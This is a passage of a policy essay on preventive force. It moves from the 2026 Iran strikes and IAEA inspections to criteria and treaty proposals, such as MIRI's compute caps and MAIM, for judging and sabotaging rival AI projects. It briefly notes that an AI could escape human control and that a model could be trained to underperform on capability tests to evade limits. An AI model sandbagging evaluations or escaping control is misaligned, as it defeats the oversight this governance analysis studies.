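The fullest legal defense appeared on April 21 in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence. He argued that it had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, that the pause in fighting had not ended the conflict, and that a state in an ongoing conflict need not reassess necessity before each attack. He added that the strikes would have passed that test anyway. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury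 and International Law”* credits him for publishing the opinion but notes that it came almost two months into the war. The department posted it online without sending it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*.

If Rubinstein's argument is right, the first judgment is unusually important, because a government that has lawfully attacked a program once can attack it again months later without showing that it is still dangerous. According to the intelligence agencies, Iran's ability to enrich uranium had fallen sharply between the two attacks.

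The Security Council held an emergency meeting on the first day. AFP's *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that Waltz told the Council the world had long agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. That principle had wide support, but it doesn't establish who may enforce it or when. Iran asked the Council to stop what it called "open armed aggression", according to L'Orient Today. As in 2025, the United States could veto any condemnation. Some of America's partners had their own interest in the war. The Washington Post reported that Saudi Arabia's crown prince had privately urged Trump to attack, which the Saudi government denied.

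### Why a state might now refuse inspectors

Inspectors could monitor much less of Iran's nuclear program after the June 2025 strikes. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July and agreed in September on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran canceled that agreement in November, when the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium. When the 2026 war began, the agency could not confirm where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was.

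The strikes therefore damaged the best independent source of facts about the program they were supposed to stop, so the next decision depended more on the attackers' own intelligence. Gabbard also cited Iran's refusal to admit inspectors as a reason for concern. The refusal may be evidence of guilt, since Iran had obstructed inspectors long before anyone bombed it. But a government that had just lost three nuclear sites would also have an innocent reason to keep the location of its remaining material secret.

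In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral required a separate resolution. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed it, and China, Russia and Niger voted against it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Eight countries abstained and one did not vote, leaving 23 in favor. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a political tool and said inspections inside the country were currently impossible. Under the treaty system, inspectors are supposed to report a violation, the board to refer it to the Council, and the Council to decide what to do, but in this case two rounds of bombing came before the referral.

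An example with invented figures shows how this could change another government's choice. Suppose a government that only wants to avoid attack faces a 40 percent chance of one if it refuses inspectors. If it admits them, there is a 70 percent chance of a clean report, which lowers the risk to 10 percent, and a 30 percent chance of a bad one, which raises it to 60 percent. Its overall risk is then 7 + 18 = 25 percent, so it should admit them. Now suppose rivals ignore clean reports, so the risk after one stays at 40 percent. Admitting inspectors then brings a risk of 28 + 18 = 46 percent, so the government should refuse. The result depends on whether a clean report lowers the risk of attack, and Osirak suggests that it may not.

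Inspectors can also help an attacker without meaning to. Outside analysts used the centrifuge counts in IAEA reports to work out roughly how much damage Stuxnet had done, and the saboteurs could have done the same. Other governments can draw an uncomfortable comparison between Iran and North Korea, which expelled its inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and has not had its reactors bombed.

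### The comparison with AI

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. In both cases, the attacker tries to disable a project before it is finished. The Iranian case also supports their prediction that a powerful state may attack a program it fears even when the attack is illegal and talks are under way.

Iran is a poor example of deterrence because the threat of sabotage didn't stop it from enriching uranium. It enriched to 20 percent in 2010, the year researchers discovered Stuxnet, and to 60 percent in 2021. It showed the most restraint under the 2015 agreement, which combined limits with inspections. A defender of MAIM could reasonably answer that the threat of attack helped persuade Iran to negotiate, which would fit their hope that deterrence leads to verification. But the United States then abandoned the agreement while inspectors were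 still reporting that Iran was complying.

Iran could fire missiles at Israel and at American bases, but it had no prospect of wrecking the American nuclear arsenal in return. China could seriously damage American data centers. An American president would therefore have more reason to demand good evidence before attacking a Chinese AI project, and may be less ready to attack one than the three attacks on Iran suggest.

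Stuxnet also gave no warning of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja expect from early sabotage, because its designers wanted the Iranians to blame faulty machines.

The facts about Iran were also much easier to establish than the facts about an AI project would be. Iran had signed a treaty that prohibited it from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors could weigh its uranium and measure the enrichment, and few people seriously disputed the results. People argued instead about whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb and how close to one they could safely come. No treaty defines a forbidden AI project, and chip counts don't reveal what a data center is doing.

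An AI project might be easier to judge than a nuclear program in one respect, because an intelligence recursion could escape control even if its owners meant no harm. Enriched uranium becomes a bomb only if somebody decides to make one. A rival worried mainly about loss of control would therefore have less need to guess foreign leaders' intentions, though it would still need to know that the recursion was happening. A rival worried about a strategic monopoly would have to guess at intentions as well.

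On June 12, 2025, Iran responded to the board's finding by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". In a letter to the Security Council, Israel treated the expansion as further proof that Iran wanted a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja would interpret a hardened AI project in much the same way. But Israel attacked the next morning, and a government expecting an attack would have wanted a secure location even for a peaceful plant.

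## General criteria for preventive force, applied to an AI project

In March 2026, the director of national intelligence told a senator that only the president could determine whether Iran was an imminent threat. Lawyers, diplomats and philosophers have long looked for a standard that would leave less to the judgment of the leader who wants to attack. They had armies, terrorists and nuclear weapons in mind, but their proposals are general enough to apply to an AI project.

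### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

Discussions of preventive force usually start with the burning of the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States at night and destroyed the boat, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. At least one American died. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, told Britain it would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Lord Ashburton, a British envoy, accepted this standard the next year and insisted that the raid had met it. Webster never agreed that it had, but he accepted Ashburton's expression of regret, and no outsider ruled on who was right.

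Preventive action fails this standard almost by definition. A government considering an attack on a project that might be dangerous next year has time to deliberate and to try negotiation or sanctions first. Even preemptive attacks rarely meet it. Michael Doyle, a political scientist at Columbia University and a former UN official, says he found only one historical case that did, the Netherlands' action against Japan on December 8, 1941, before an expected Japanese attack. In the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the transcript of a talk about his book of that name, he says he thinks even the facts of that case are a little doubtful.

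Doyle considers the *Caroline* standard too strict for threats from terrorists and aggressive states that may have weapons of mass destruction. A defender can also lose its last chance to stop a weapon long before anyone is ready to use it, as Israel argued about the Osirak reactor.

The philosopher David Luban concludes in a 2004 article, parts of which appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), that giving every state a right to preventive war would justify too many wars. Two hostile neighbors would each have a right to attack, which would make each more dangerous to the other. He would allow preventive war only against serious threats from rogue states. He excludes threats to a country's economic interests and threats whose seriousness doesn't depend on anything the target is deliberately doing.

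Henry Shue (2005), another philosopher, complains that Luban "largely defends" the Bush administration's policy. This is a little harsh, since Luban rejects the general right that other states could have claimed under that policy. But Luban's view still requires someone to decide which states are rogues.

### The UN panel's five criteria

In September 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that states claiming a right to act alone were challenging the basis of world peace. Gareth Evans points out in *When is it right to fight?* that such a claim makes the attacking state "in effect, the sole judge" of whether a threat exists. Annan appointed a panel of 16 to study the problem, including Evans, a former Australian foreign minister. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, former Russian prime minister Yevgeny Primakov and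 former American national security adviser Brent Scowcroft were also members.

The panel's report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), gives five criteria that the Security Council should consider before it authorizes force:

- Seriousness of threat: the threatened harm is clear and serious enough to justify force.
- Proper purpose: the main purpose is to halt or avert the threat, whatever other motives there may be.
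- Last resort: the Council has explored every non-military option and has reasonable grounds to believe that none would work.
- Proportional means: the action is the minimum necessary in scale, duration and intensity.
- Balance of consequences: the action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

A state that met all five criteria would still have no right to carry out a preventive attack alone. The United Nations panel accepted that states may defend themselves against an imminent attack. But it thought that letting them decide for themselves to attack over a more distant threat was too dangerous to world order, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said a state with good evidence of such a threat should take it to the Security Council, which can authorize force even before the threat is imminent.

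The panel argued that if the Council refuses, there is by definition time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. This is true of the time before an attack, but the chance to prevent the attack may end much sooner. The panel acknowledged this objection, giving the example of fallout from bombing a working reactor. It judged its rule to be the safest overall, but did not show that waiting is safe in every case.

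The veto is a more obvious problem for AI. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so neither could get authorization to sabotage the other's project. The panel wanted to make the Council work better rather than look for an alternative. One article summarized by the Carnegie Council similarly argues that the right to preventive war would return to individual states only if the Security Council proved wholly ineffective.

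There is also a case for the veto. The political scientist Inis Claude compared it to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it shuts the Council down when great powers are in sharp conflict. An attack on Chinese data centers could start a world war even if the UN had approved it. But the veto stops only the Council, so a permanent member can still attack without its approval.

A critique published by the Hoover Institution argues that the panel ignored the incentives that states respond to. The panel had admitted that its criteria would not produce agreement "with push-button predictability", but hoped they would make agreement easier. World leaders did not adopt the criteria at the UN's 2005 summit, but The Strategist's *When may states use force?* describes them as very widely accepted. Governments give up little by accepting them, because each government will judge its own actions.

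### Penalties for being wrong

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) try to change those incentives. Banta (2018) counts their proposal and Doyle's among the most sophisticated attempts to justify preventive war without allowing too much of it.

Under their plan, a state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review. After the attack, the reviewers check whether the state's claims were accurate and whether it used too much force. If they find against the state, it faces penalties. A government that opposed a justified attack could face penalties too. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own rules for holding the state to account before and after an attack.

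A powerful state might lose the review and refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it put money in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis. A permanent member might also veto the reviewers' findings. To prevent this, the Council could agree in advance to treat the review as a procedural matter, which needs nine votes and allows no veto. This might not be enough, because in the 1940s the Soviet Union sometimes vetoed the decision about whether a matter was procedural.

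A deposit could offset a competitor's bias. In the first section's formula, *F* is the harm of a mistaken strike, *M* is the harm that a justified strike averts, and *B* is the benefit of setting back a rival. Let *K* be a deposit that the attacker loses if the project turns out to be harmless. The attacker then gains from striking when the probability of danger satisfies

*p* > (*F* + *K* − *B*) / (*F* + *M* + *K*).

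With *M* at ten times *F* and *B* at half of *F*, the threshold without a deposit was about 4.5 percent, half of what it would be for a state with no competitive interest. A deposit of 0.55*F* raises it back to 9 percent. The deposit has to be slightly larger than the benefit because the attacker always gets the benefit but loses the deposit only when it is wrong. If reviewers recognize only half of the mistakes, the deposit must be twice as large. On these figures, if delaying a rival's AI were worth $500 billion to the attacker, the deposit would have to be about $550 billion even if reviewers caught every mistake, and it is hard to imagine any government agreeing to that.

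The philosopher Steven Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, raises a different objection, that an attacker would have to show that the target is already liable for aggression it has not committed. One possible answer comes from the criminal law of conspiracy, which Buchanan and Keohane cite. The police can arrest people for planning a murder before anyone gets hurt. The comparison works fairly well for a government planning to dominate its rivals with AI, but less well for one that might lose control of an AI by accident, since conspirators intend the crime.

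The coalition of democracies is probably the weakest part of the plan, because the states most likely to join are friends of the United States and China could not join at all. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* makes the best case for such a coalition. It argues that a government that can't persuade its fellow democracies should hesitate, as the United States should have done over Iraq. A coalition of friends can therefore still be a useful check on a bad case for an attack, but a Chinese official would have little reason to regard its approval as impartial. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became skeptical about letting a democratic coalition authorize force. For humanitarian intervention, they preferred to let a state choose in advance which others could intervene in a defined emergency.

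### Whether to write the exception down

Doyle thinks the *Caroline* standard allows too little and the Bush doctrine far too much. According to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, the arguments for the Bush doctrine could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons. He proposes four standards. A Cato Institute review quotes his definitions of three of them: lethality is the likely loss of life if the threat remains, likelihood is the probability that the threat will occur, and legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and deliberation. In the talk, he explains the fourth, legality, as whether the target has broken the law and whether the response breaks as little of it as possible. He thinks the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 was justified, for example, but that an invasion would not have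 been.

The Cato reviewer objects that the four standards leave out procedure, but Doyle describes one in detail in the Carnegie Council talk. He says a president who learns that a terrorist group is acquiring a nuclear weapon, and that the country sheltering the group will not act, should inform Congress and then present the evidence to the Security Council. If a permanent member casts an unjustified veto, the president should ask Congress to declare war, try diplomacy one last time and then carry out a limited strike. Afterwards, a national and an international commission should investigate the president's decision.

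Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, agreed with everything except the right to go ahead after a veto. He argued that a clever lawyer could make almost any case fit the four standards. He had met Kim Jong Il, who made threats, had dangerous weapons and might or might not have meant what he said. Koh thought he could have written a justification for attacking North Korea that day. Every other state would have the same right, so the decision would fall to the least rational government. States might also attack because they expected others to attack them.

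Koh would keep a complete ban on preventive attacks that the Security Council has not approved. A leader facing a real emergency could break the rule and plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to avoid hitting a bus full of children. Koh said people who know they are breaking a rule tend to stop as soon as they can. Doyle replied that he would rather have a president argue the case before Congress and the Security Council than decide alone and look for a justification later.

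These positions can be combined. A president could argue the case for an attack beforehand, lose, attack anyway, and then admit to breaking the law. Neither approach works when the attack is secret, as with Stuxnet, because the attacker doesn't argue its case beforehand or plead necessity afterwards.

### Judging the regime

*A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) argues that states have a collective duty to prevent governments without internal checks on their power from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In an open society, domestic opponents can expose or resist what the government does, but outsiders may discover the danger from a closed society too late. Recognizing the duty would shift the burden of proof from the states that suspect a program to the state they suspect.

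Most of the measures they have in mind, such as sanctions and inspections, fall short of force. If force becomes necessary, they prefer that the Security Council authorize it. Their next choices, in order, are the regional organization most affected, another organization with a broad membership such as NATO, and states acting alone or in a coalition.

In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) objects that law should judge what states do rather than what they are. He thinks the proposal requires too little evidence and accepts alternatives to the Security Council too readily, and points out that NATO's approval would appeal less to countries outside it. He also fears that such a broad license would discredit the Responsibility to Protect, a narrower principle he had helped develop for stopping mass killing. His own rule is that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence for it, the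 more international support a state needs before using coercion.

Feinstein and Slaughter say that they are not dividing governments into good and bad, and that open societies must obey the same treaties. But they limit the duty to cases where it can do some good, and they think these include North Korea but not China, even under Mao. So the best-known proposal to judge regimes excludes the country that American strategists most want to deter from dangerous AI. Slaughter also accepted that good intentions are not enough. In *The duty to prevent*, she concluded that the Iraq war had not fully met any of her criteria, and compared the approval a state needs before intervening to a police warrant.

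The character of a regime matters more for some AI dangers than for others. A strategic monopoly might be less frightening if courts, voters and a free press could restrain its owner. These institutions might also help expose careless safety work, but they would not make it easier to stop an AI that had already escaped.

### A recursion in three months

Suppose state A has strong but incomplete evidence that state B will start an intelligence recursion in 12 weeks. A's spies have a copy of the laboratory's schedule, and an engineer there has told them that people will soon stop approving experiments. They put the chance of a recursion at 70 percent, but they don't know whether B could shut it down or what B would do with the result. A's hackers could corrupt the project's software and delay it by six months. A's own leading laboratory plans to start a recursion at about the same time as B.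 Both states have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

| Criterion | Result for A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* standard | Fails | B is not about to attack, and A has 12 weeks to deliberate |
| Security Council authorization | Fails | B will veto it |
| Seriousness of threat, lethality and likelihood | Disputed | A and B disagree about how dangerous a recursion is |
| Proper purpose | Doubtful | A is preparing to do the same thing |
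| Last resort | Fails for now | A has not offered to pause its own project |
| Proportional means | Rules out missiles | Hackers could cause enough delay |
| Balance of consequences | Mostly disputed | It depends largely on the same estimates of danger |
| Legality of B's project | Counts against A | No treaty forbids a recursion |
| Character of the regime | Depends on who B is | The same evidence counts for more against a closed society |

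The criteria of seriousness of threat, lethality and likelihood mostly restate the dispute. Suppose A thinks a recursion in B would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Given the 70 percent chance of a recursion, the overall chance of catastrophe is 17.5 percent, well above the 9 percent at which the president in the first section would strike. B's scientists put the risk from a recursion at 2 percent, which makes the overall chance 1.4 percent. Even if B accepted everything in A's intelligence report, the two governments would still disagree about whether the threat was serious enough to justify force.

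The balance of consequences depends partly on whether the sabotage would work, which can be settled separately. If B keeps a clean copy of its software and could recover in two weeks, A gains very little and risks a war. In that case A should hold back, however dangerous the recursion might be.

Doyle's way around a veto is also hard to apply. He would allow A to proceed if the veto was wrong on the merits and in light of earlier cases, but there are no earlier cases involving AI, and A itself would decide whether B's veto was wrong. A could still learn from the votes of the other 13 members. If most of its friends voted against it, A would have good reason to doubt its case.

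Buchanan and Keohane's procedure would test how confident A was. A government that put the danger at 17.5 percent might risk a deposit that a less worried government would refuse to risk. B would also have a reason to admit the reviewers afterwards, since it could receive compensation if its project was harmless. But A would first have to show its evidence to the Council, where B has a seat. B could then identify the engineer and remove the hackers from its network within days.

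### What A's own project changes

A says it wants to prevent an AI from escaping human control. Suppose A and its rival B each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing control of their AI. If both go ahead, the chance that at least one AI escapes is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Sabotaging B lowers it to 20 percent for as long as the delay lasts. A could get the same reduction without attacking anyone by pausing its own project, so sabotage alone is an odd choice if loss of control is A's main concern.

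A might reply that its own laboratory is much safer. If A's risk is 5 percent and B's is still 20 percent, the combined risk is 24 percent. Sabotaging B would reduce it to 5 percent, while a pause by A would reduce it only to 20 percent. The case for sabotage then depends on A's opinion of its own safety work, which outsiders could check only if A let them into its laboratory.

If A mainly fears that B will gain a strategic monopoly, A would increase that danger by pausing its own project. But if A delays B by six months and carries on, A becomes the state most likely to gain a monopoly, and other countries could be dominated by A instead of B.

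The United Nations panel's definition of proper purpose allows A to have other motives as long as its main purpose is to avert the threat. Following the earlier logic of costly signals, a useful test is whether A would still order the sabotage if it had to pause its own recursion for the same six months. A could pass by actually pausing, even if it kept the sabotage secret.

The last-resort criterion is harder for A to meet because A has its own project. A government with no AI industry might run out of things to offer B, but A can offer a mutual pause with inspections. Until it does, it can't claim to have explored every non-military option. The offer is risky, since B could agree and cheat, or use the time to find A's hackers. Suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the recursion if A says nothing, but only 50 percent after talks have warned B. If there is a 40 percent chance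 that B accepts a pause and keeps to it, and A always finds out in time if B refuses or cheats, talking first stops the recursion in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of cases.

By talking first, A would give up 10 percentage points of protection for a 40 percent chance of avoiding an attack on a nuclear power. If the chance of a reliable pause were above 60 percent, talking first would also be the better way to stop the recursion. A could reasonably skip the talks if it had good evidence that B would only pretend to agree, but not merely because it didn't want to pause its own project.

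B's spies may meanwhile have obtained A's schedule, which would give B equally strong evidence that A will start a recursion in 12 weeks. No treaty forbids A's project either. B would therefore get the same result as A on every criterion in the table, except perhaps the character of the regime. If A's lawyers decide that the criteria allow an attack in week 10, B's lawyers can reach the same conclusion about A, and B has a reason to attack in week 9.

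## Proposed rules and bodies for judging AI projects

When two governments apply the same general criteria to each other, both may decide to attack first. Buchanan and Keohane propose restraining them with reviewers and a deposit. Some AI proposals go further by specifying the forbidden activity in advance and naming a body to decide whether anyone is doing it. Other strategists propose that both governments promise not to strike at all.

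### A treaty that limits training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Abecassis's critique of MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an earlier proposal for such a moratorium.

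The draft's main threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones need none. Developers could keep using their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits, which are strict by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

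To enforce the limits, governments would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a registered facility that inspectors could watch. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and four years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of one small hidden cluster could train modest models without permission, but would take years to break the main ban.

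The draft also avoids the argument over intentions that made Iran so hard to judge. Parties must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A government could not excuse a training run over the limit by saying it only wanted a better medical model, although it could ask for an exemption beforehand.

Better algorithms can make up for having less computing power, so the draft also restricts research on them. Checking that nobody is inventing more efficient methods is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organizations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They acknowledge that governments could abuse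 these powers.

### What each veto protects

A Coalition Technical Body would monitor the registered facilities and pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, which would also keep spying for themselves. An Executive Council would oversee it, initially with the United States and China as its only members. The council could act only when both agreed, and either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

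Under the draft, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve a declared run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it can start, so either country could stop it. Both countries' council members must also approve a visit before inspectors can enter a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own data center. The draft would therefore control a great power's declared projects much better than its secret ones.

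Scher and colleagues modeled these surprise visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it. If the AI council adopted that rule, the accused country could not block an inspection alone. The accuser might then demand visits to look for trade secrets, but the draft already limits each country to 20 inspections a year.

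A competitor could also abuse the veto over training. The draft lets an American or Chinese inspector refuse to approve a foreign company's run without giving a reason. As with chip controls, a mistaken refusal does fairly little harm, which makes refusing for competitive reasons more tempting.

### Attack first, review later

A state would not need the council's permission to use force. Under the draft, any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The party should normally first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip them in an emergency. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

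The United States and China could act as outside reviewers if one smaller country attacked another. But if the United States attacked a Chinese data center, it would presumably have to vote for any finding against itself, because the draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions and does not exclude the accused. The attack most likely to start a world war would therefore get the weakest review. Excluding both the attacker and the target from the vote would be fairer, but in this case it would leave no council members to vote.

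Parties also promise not to retaliate against a protective action that meets the rules. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles have hit its data centers, especially if it disputes the evidence.

A great power that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining parties could attack it if it later worked toward superintelligence, as they could a state that had never joined. When a great power refuses to cooperate, the draft therefore relies on something close to MAIM, with a clearer red line. Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to their plan, and that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires. Their precedents include Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, cases in which the attackers judged the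 danger themselves.

They also suggest that the two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would make a mistaken attack far less deadly, but the attacker would still benefit from crippling a competitor. The main restraint would be the fear of losing its own clusters in return.

The draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a government that expelled the inspectors and began a forbidden run might finish it before the explanation was due. A data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, running at half speed, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours and about 21 times as much in five days.

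AIs that already exist are even harder to deal with. The draft mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues say that once an AI can automate much of AI research, the rules would also have to cover its use. In the data-center case in the first section, most researchers had left, but new versions of the model kept appearing. Inspectors monitoring the chips might see only several small training runs and permitted use of an approved model. The research itself could still break the rules, and someone would have to read it to find out. MIRI's team thought in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further progress could weaken it.

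Governments would also have to agree on when to end the halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it unclear what conditions should determine this. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include a years-long record of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But either council member could block a change to the agreement, and a government that expected to lose a renewed race would have a reason to find the safety evidence unconvincing.

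### More governments with the power to intervene

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would extend MAIM to many countries. An international organization would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. The organization and its members would watch for projects elsewhere that exceeded agreed limits on capability, and would adjust the limits as the technology changed. The organization could cut off access to its computers, and states could use shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone.

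At first the organization would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, when a nine-member High Authority could bind six governments by majority vote. That would probably deny any single government a veto, which gives the United States and China a reason to stay out. If they stayed out, European states and other willing countries would form a coalition and declare in advance what kinds of project might lead them to intervene. These declarations are meant to persuade people in the two countries that racing is self-defeating. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so Washington and Beijing could not simply ignore them, but carrying out a threat against either superpower's data centers would still be extremely dangerous.

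The declared thresholds would be deliberately vague. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threshold can deter, but each member would interpret these thresholds separately.

Majority voting and a right to act alone lead to very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose five states independently judge a project that none of them owns. Each recognizes a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly judges a harmless one to be dangerous 10 percent of the time.

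| States that must agree | Chance of acting against a harmless project | Chance of acting against a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Majority voting among five states does very well here because three would have to make the same mistake. In practice, all five might rely on the same inspectors, so one bad report could mislead them all. Some would also vote with their allies. The majority can restrain a nervous government only if that government has given up the right to act alone. Multi-sovereign deterrence preserves that right for extreme cases, when governments are likely to be most frightened.

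Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a single project with a monopoly on AGI, modeled on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. If the great powers joined, they would have fewer rival projects to judge, but they would still need a way to tell whether a laboratory outside the monopoly was building AGI.

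### Where to draw the line

Any of these bodies would need a red line that is unavoidable, monitorable and clear to both sides, to use the terms of MIRI's analysis of MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage is stable only if states can see much of each other's projects. Security must therefore be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

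Barnett and Scher, who favor a coordinated halt, judge the risk of war to be high under mutual sabotage and low under a halt. If parties enforced a halt with protective actions, it would carry some of the same risk as sabotage.

The main candidates for a red line are computing power, measured capability, and the share of AI research done without people.

| Test | Computing power | Measured capability | Research done without people |
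|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe it? | Often, at large sites | Only with access to the model | Only with the laboratory's records |
| How could a builder cheat? | Split up runs or use better algorithms | Hide abilities during tests | Keep people in name only |
| Does it treat leader and follower alike? | Yes, if both have already passed the limit | It usually stops the leader first | It probably stops the leader first |
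| Does it fit the danger? | Loosely, and less well over time | Fairly well, with the right tests | Well for recursion, less well for monopoly |

Computing power is the easiest AI input to monitor because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers. Small sites are harder to monitor. If 16 hidden clusters of 16 H100s each could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. The chips would cost about $8 million at 2025 prices. Linking the clusters would break MIRI's rules, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

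The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²². In a December 2025 analysis, MIRI suggested that developers who are catching up might reduce the computation they need by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same model would need less than 2 × 10²² FLOP after one year, close to the level at which monitoring begins. The Technical Body's director could lower the limits in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need both powers' approval.

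Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in this kind of computing would derail rules based on training. If two laboratories trained identical models, the one with more chips could still get much better research from its copy.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but capability is too hard to predict before training. Choosing a test is also difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants in an expert discussion considered benchmark-based definitions poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or influence military outcomes. A developer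 could evade a test of those abilities by training the model to perform badly on it or by submitting a weaker version.

A single capability limit also affects the two countries differently. The best American model scores 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one scores 47, so a limit of 60 would forbid the American model but let China improve by 13 points. MIRI's cap on training would instead let both countries keep their existing models. The United States would keep its current advantage for a time but could not extend it, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. A government could therefore support whichever threshold suited its place in the race and defend the choice on safety grounds.

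The share of research done without people is the closest measure of the feared recursion, but outsiders would have to measure it inside the laboratory. Inspectors could pick experiments at random from the records and ask whether people or AIs had chosen, run and interpreted each one. If AIs had led 25 of 100 experiments, the true share would probably be between about 17 and 34 percent. If they had led 250 of 1,000, it would probably be between about 22 and 28 percent. Both estimates would depend on honest records and an agreed meaning of "led". The measure would also miss a country that gained a monopoly by using AI to design weapons while people still directed its AI research.

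The three measures would work better together if each led to a different response. A large concentration of chips could be enough to justify an inspection, since an unnecessary visit does little harm. Inspectors could then test the models and examine how the laboratory works. Using force would require much stronger evidence than any one of these measures can provide. But a great power could refuse the inspection, as it could under MIRI's draft, and its rival would then have only the number of chips as evidence.

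### Promising not to strike

Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage and have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They would then no longer need a threshold for attack or a council to apply it. The United States would still gather intelligence on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage, with dispersed and hardened data centers, better cybersecurity and plans for recovering from disasters.

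He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it depends on being able to strike first. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first.

Mazarr's plan for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI conflicts with his suggestion that it hide parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other and might imagine something worse than the truth. They could reduce this problem by protecting data centers with walls, backups and air defenses instead of hiding them.

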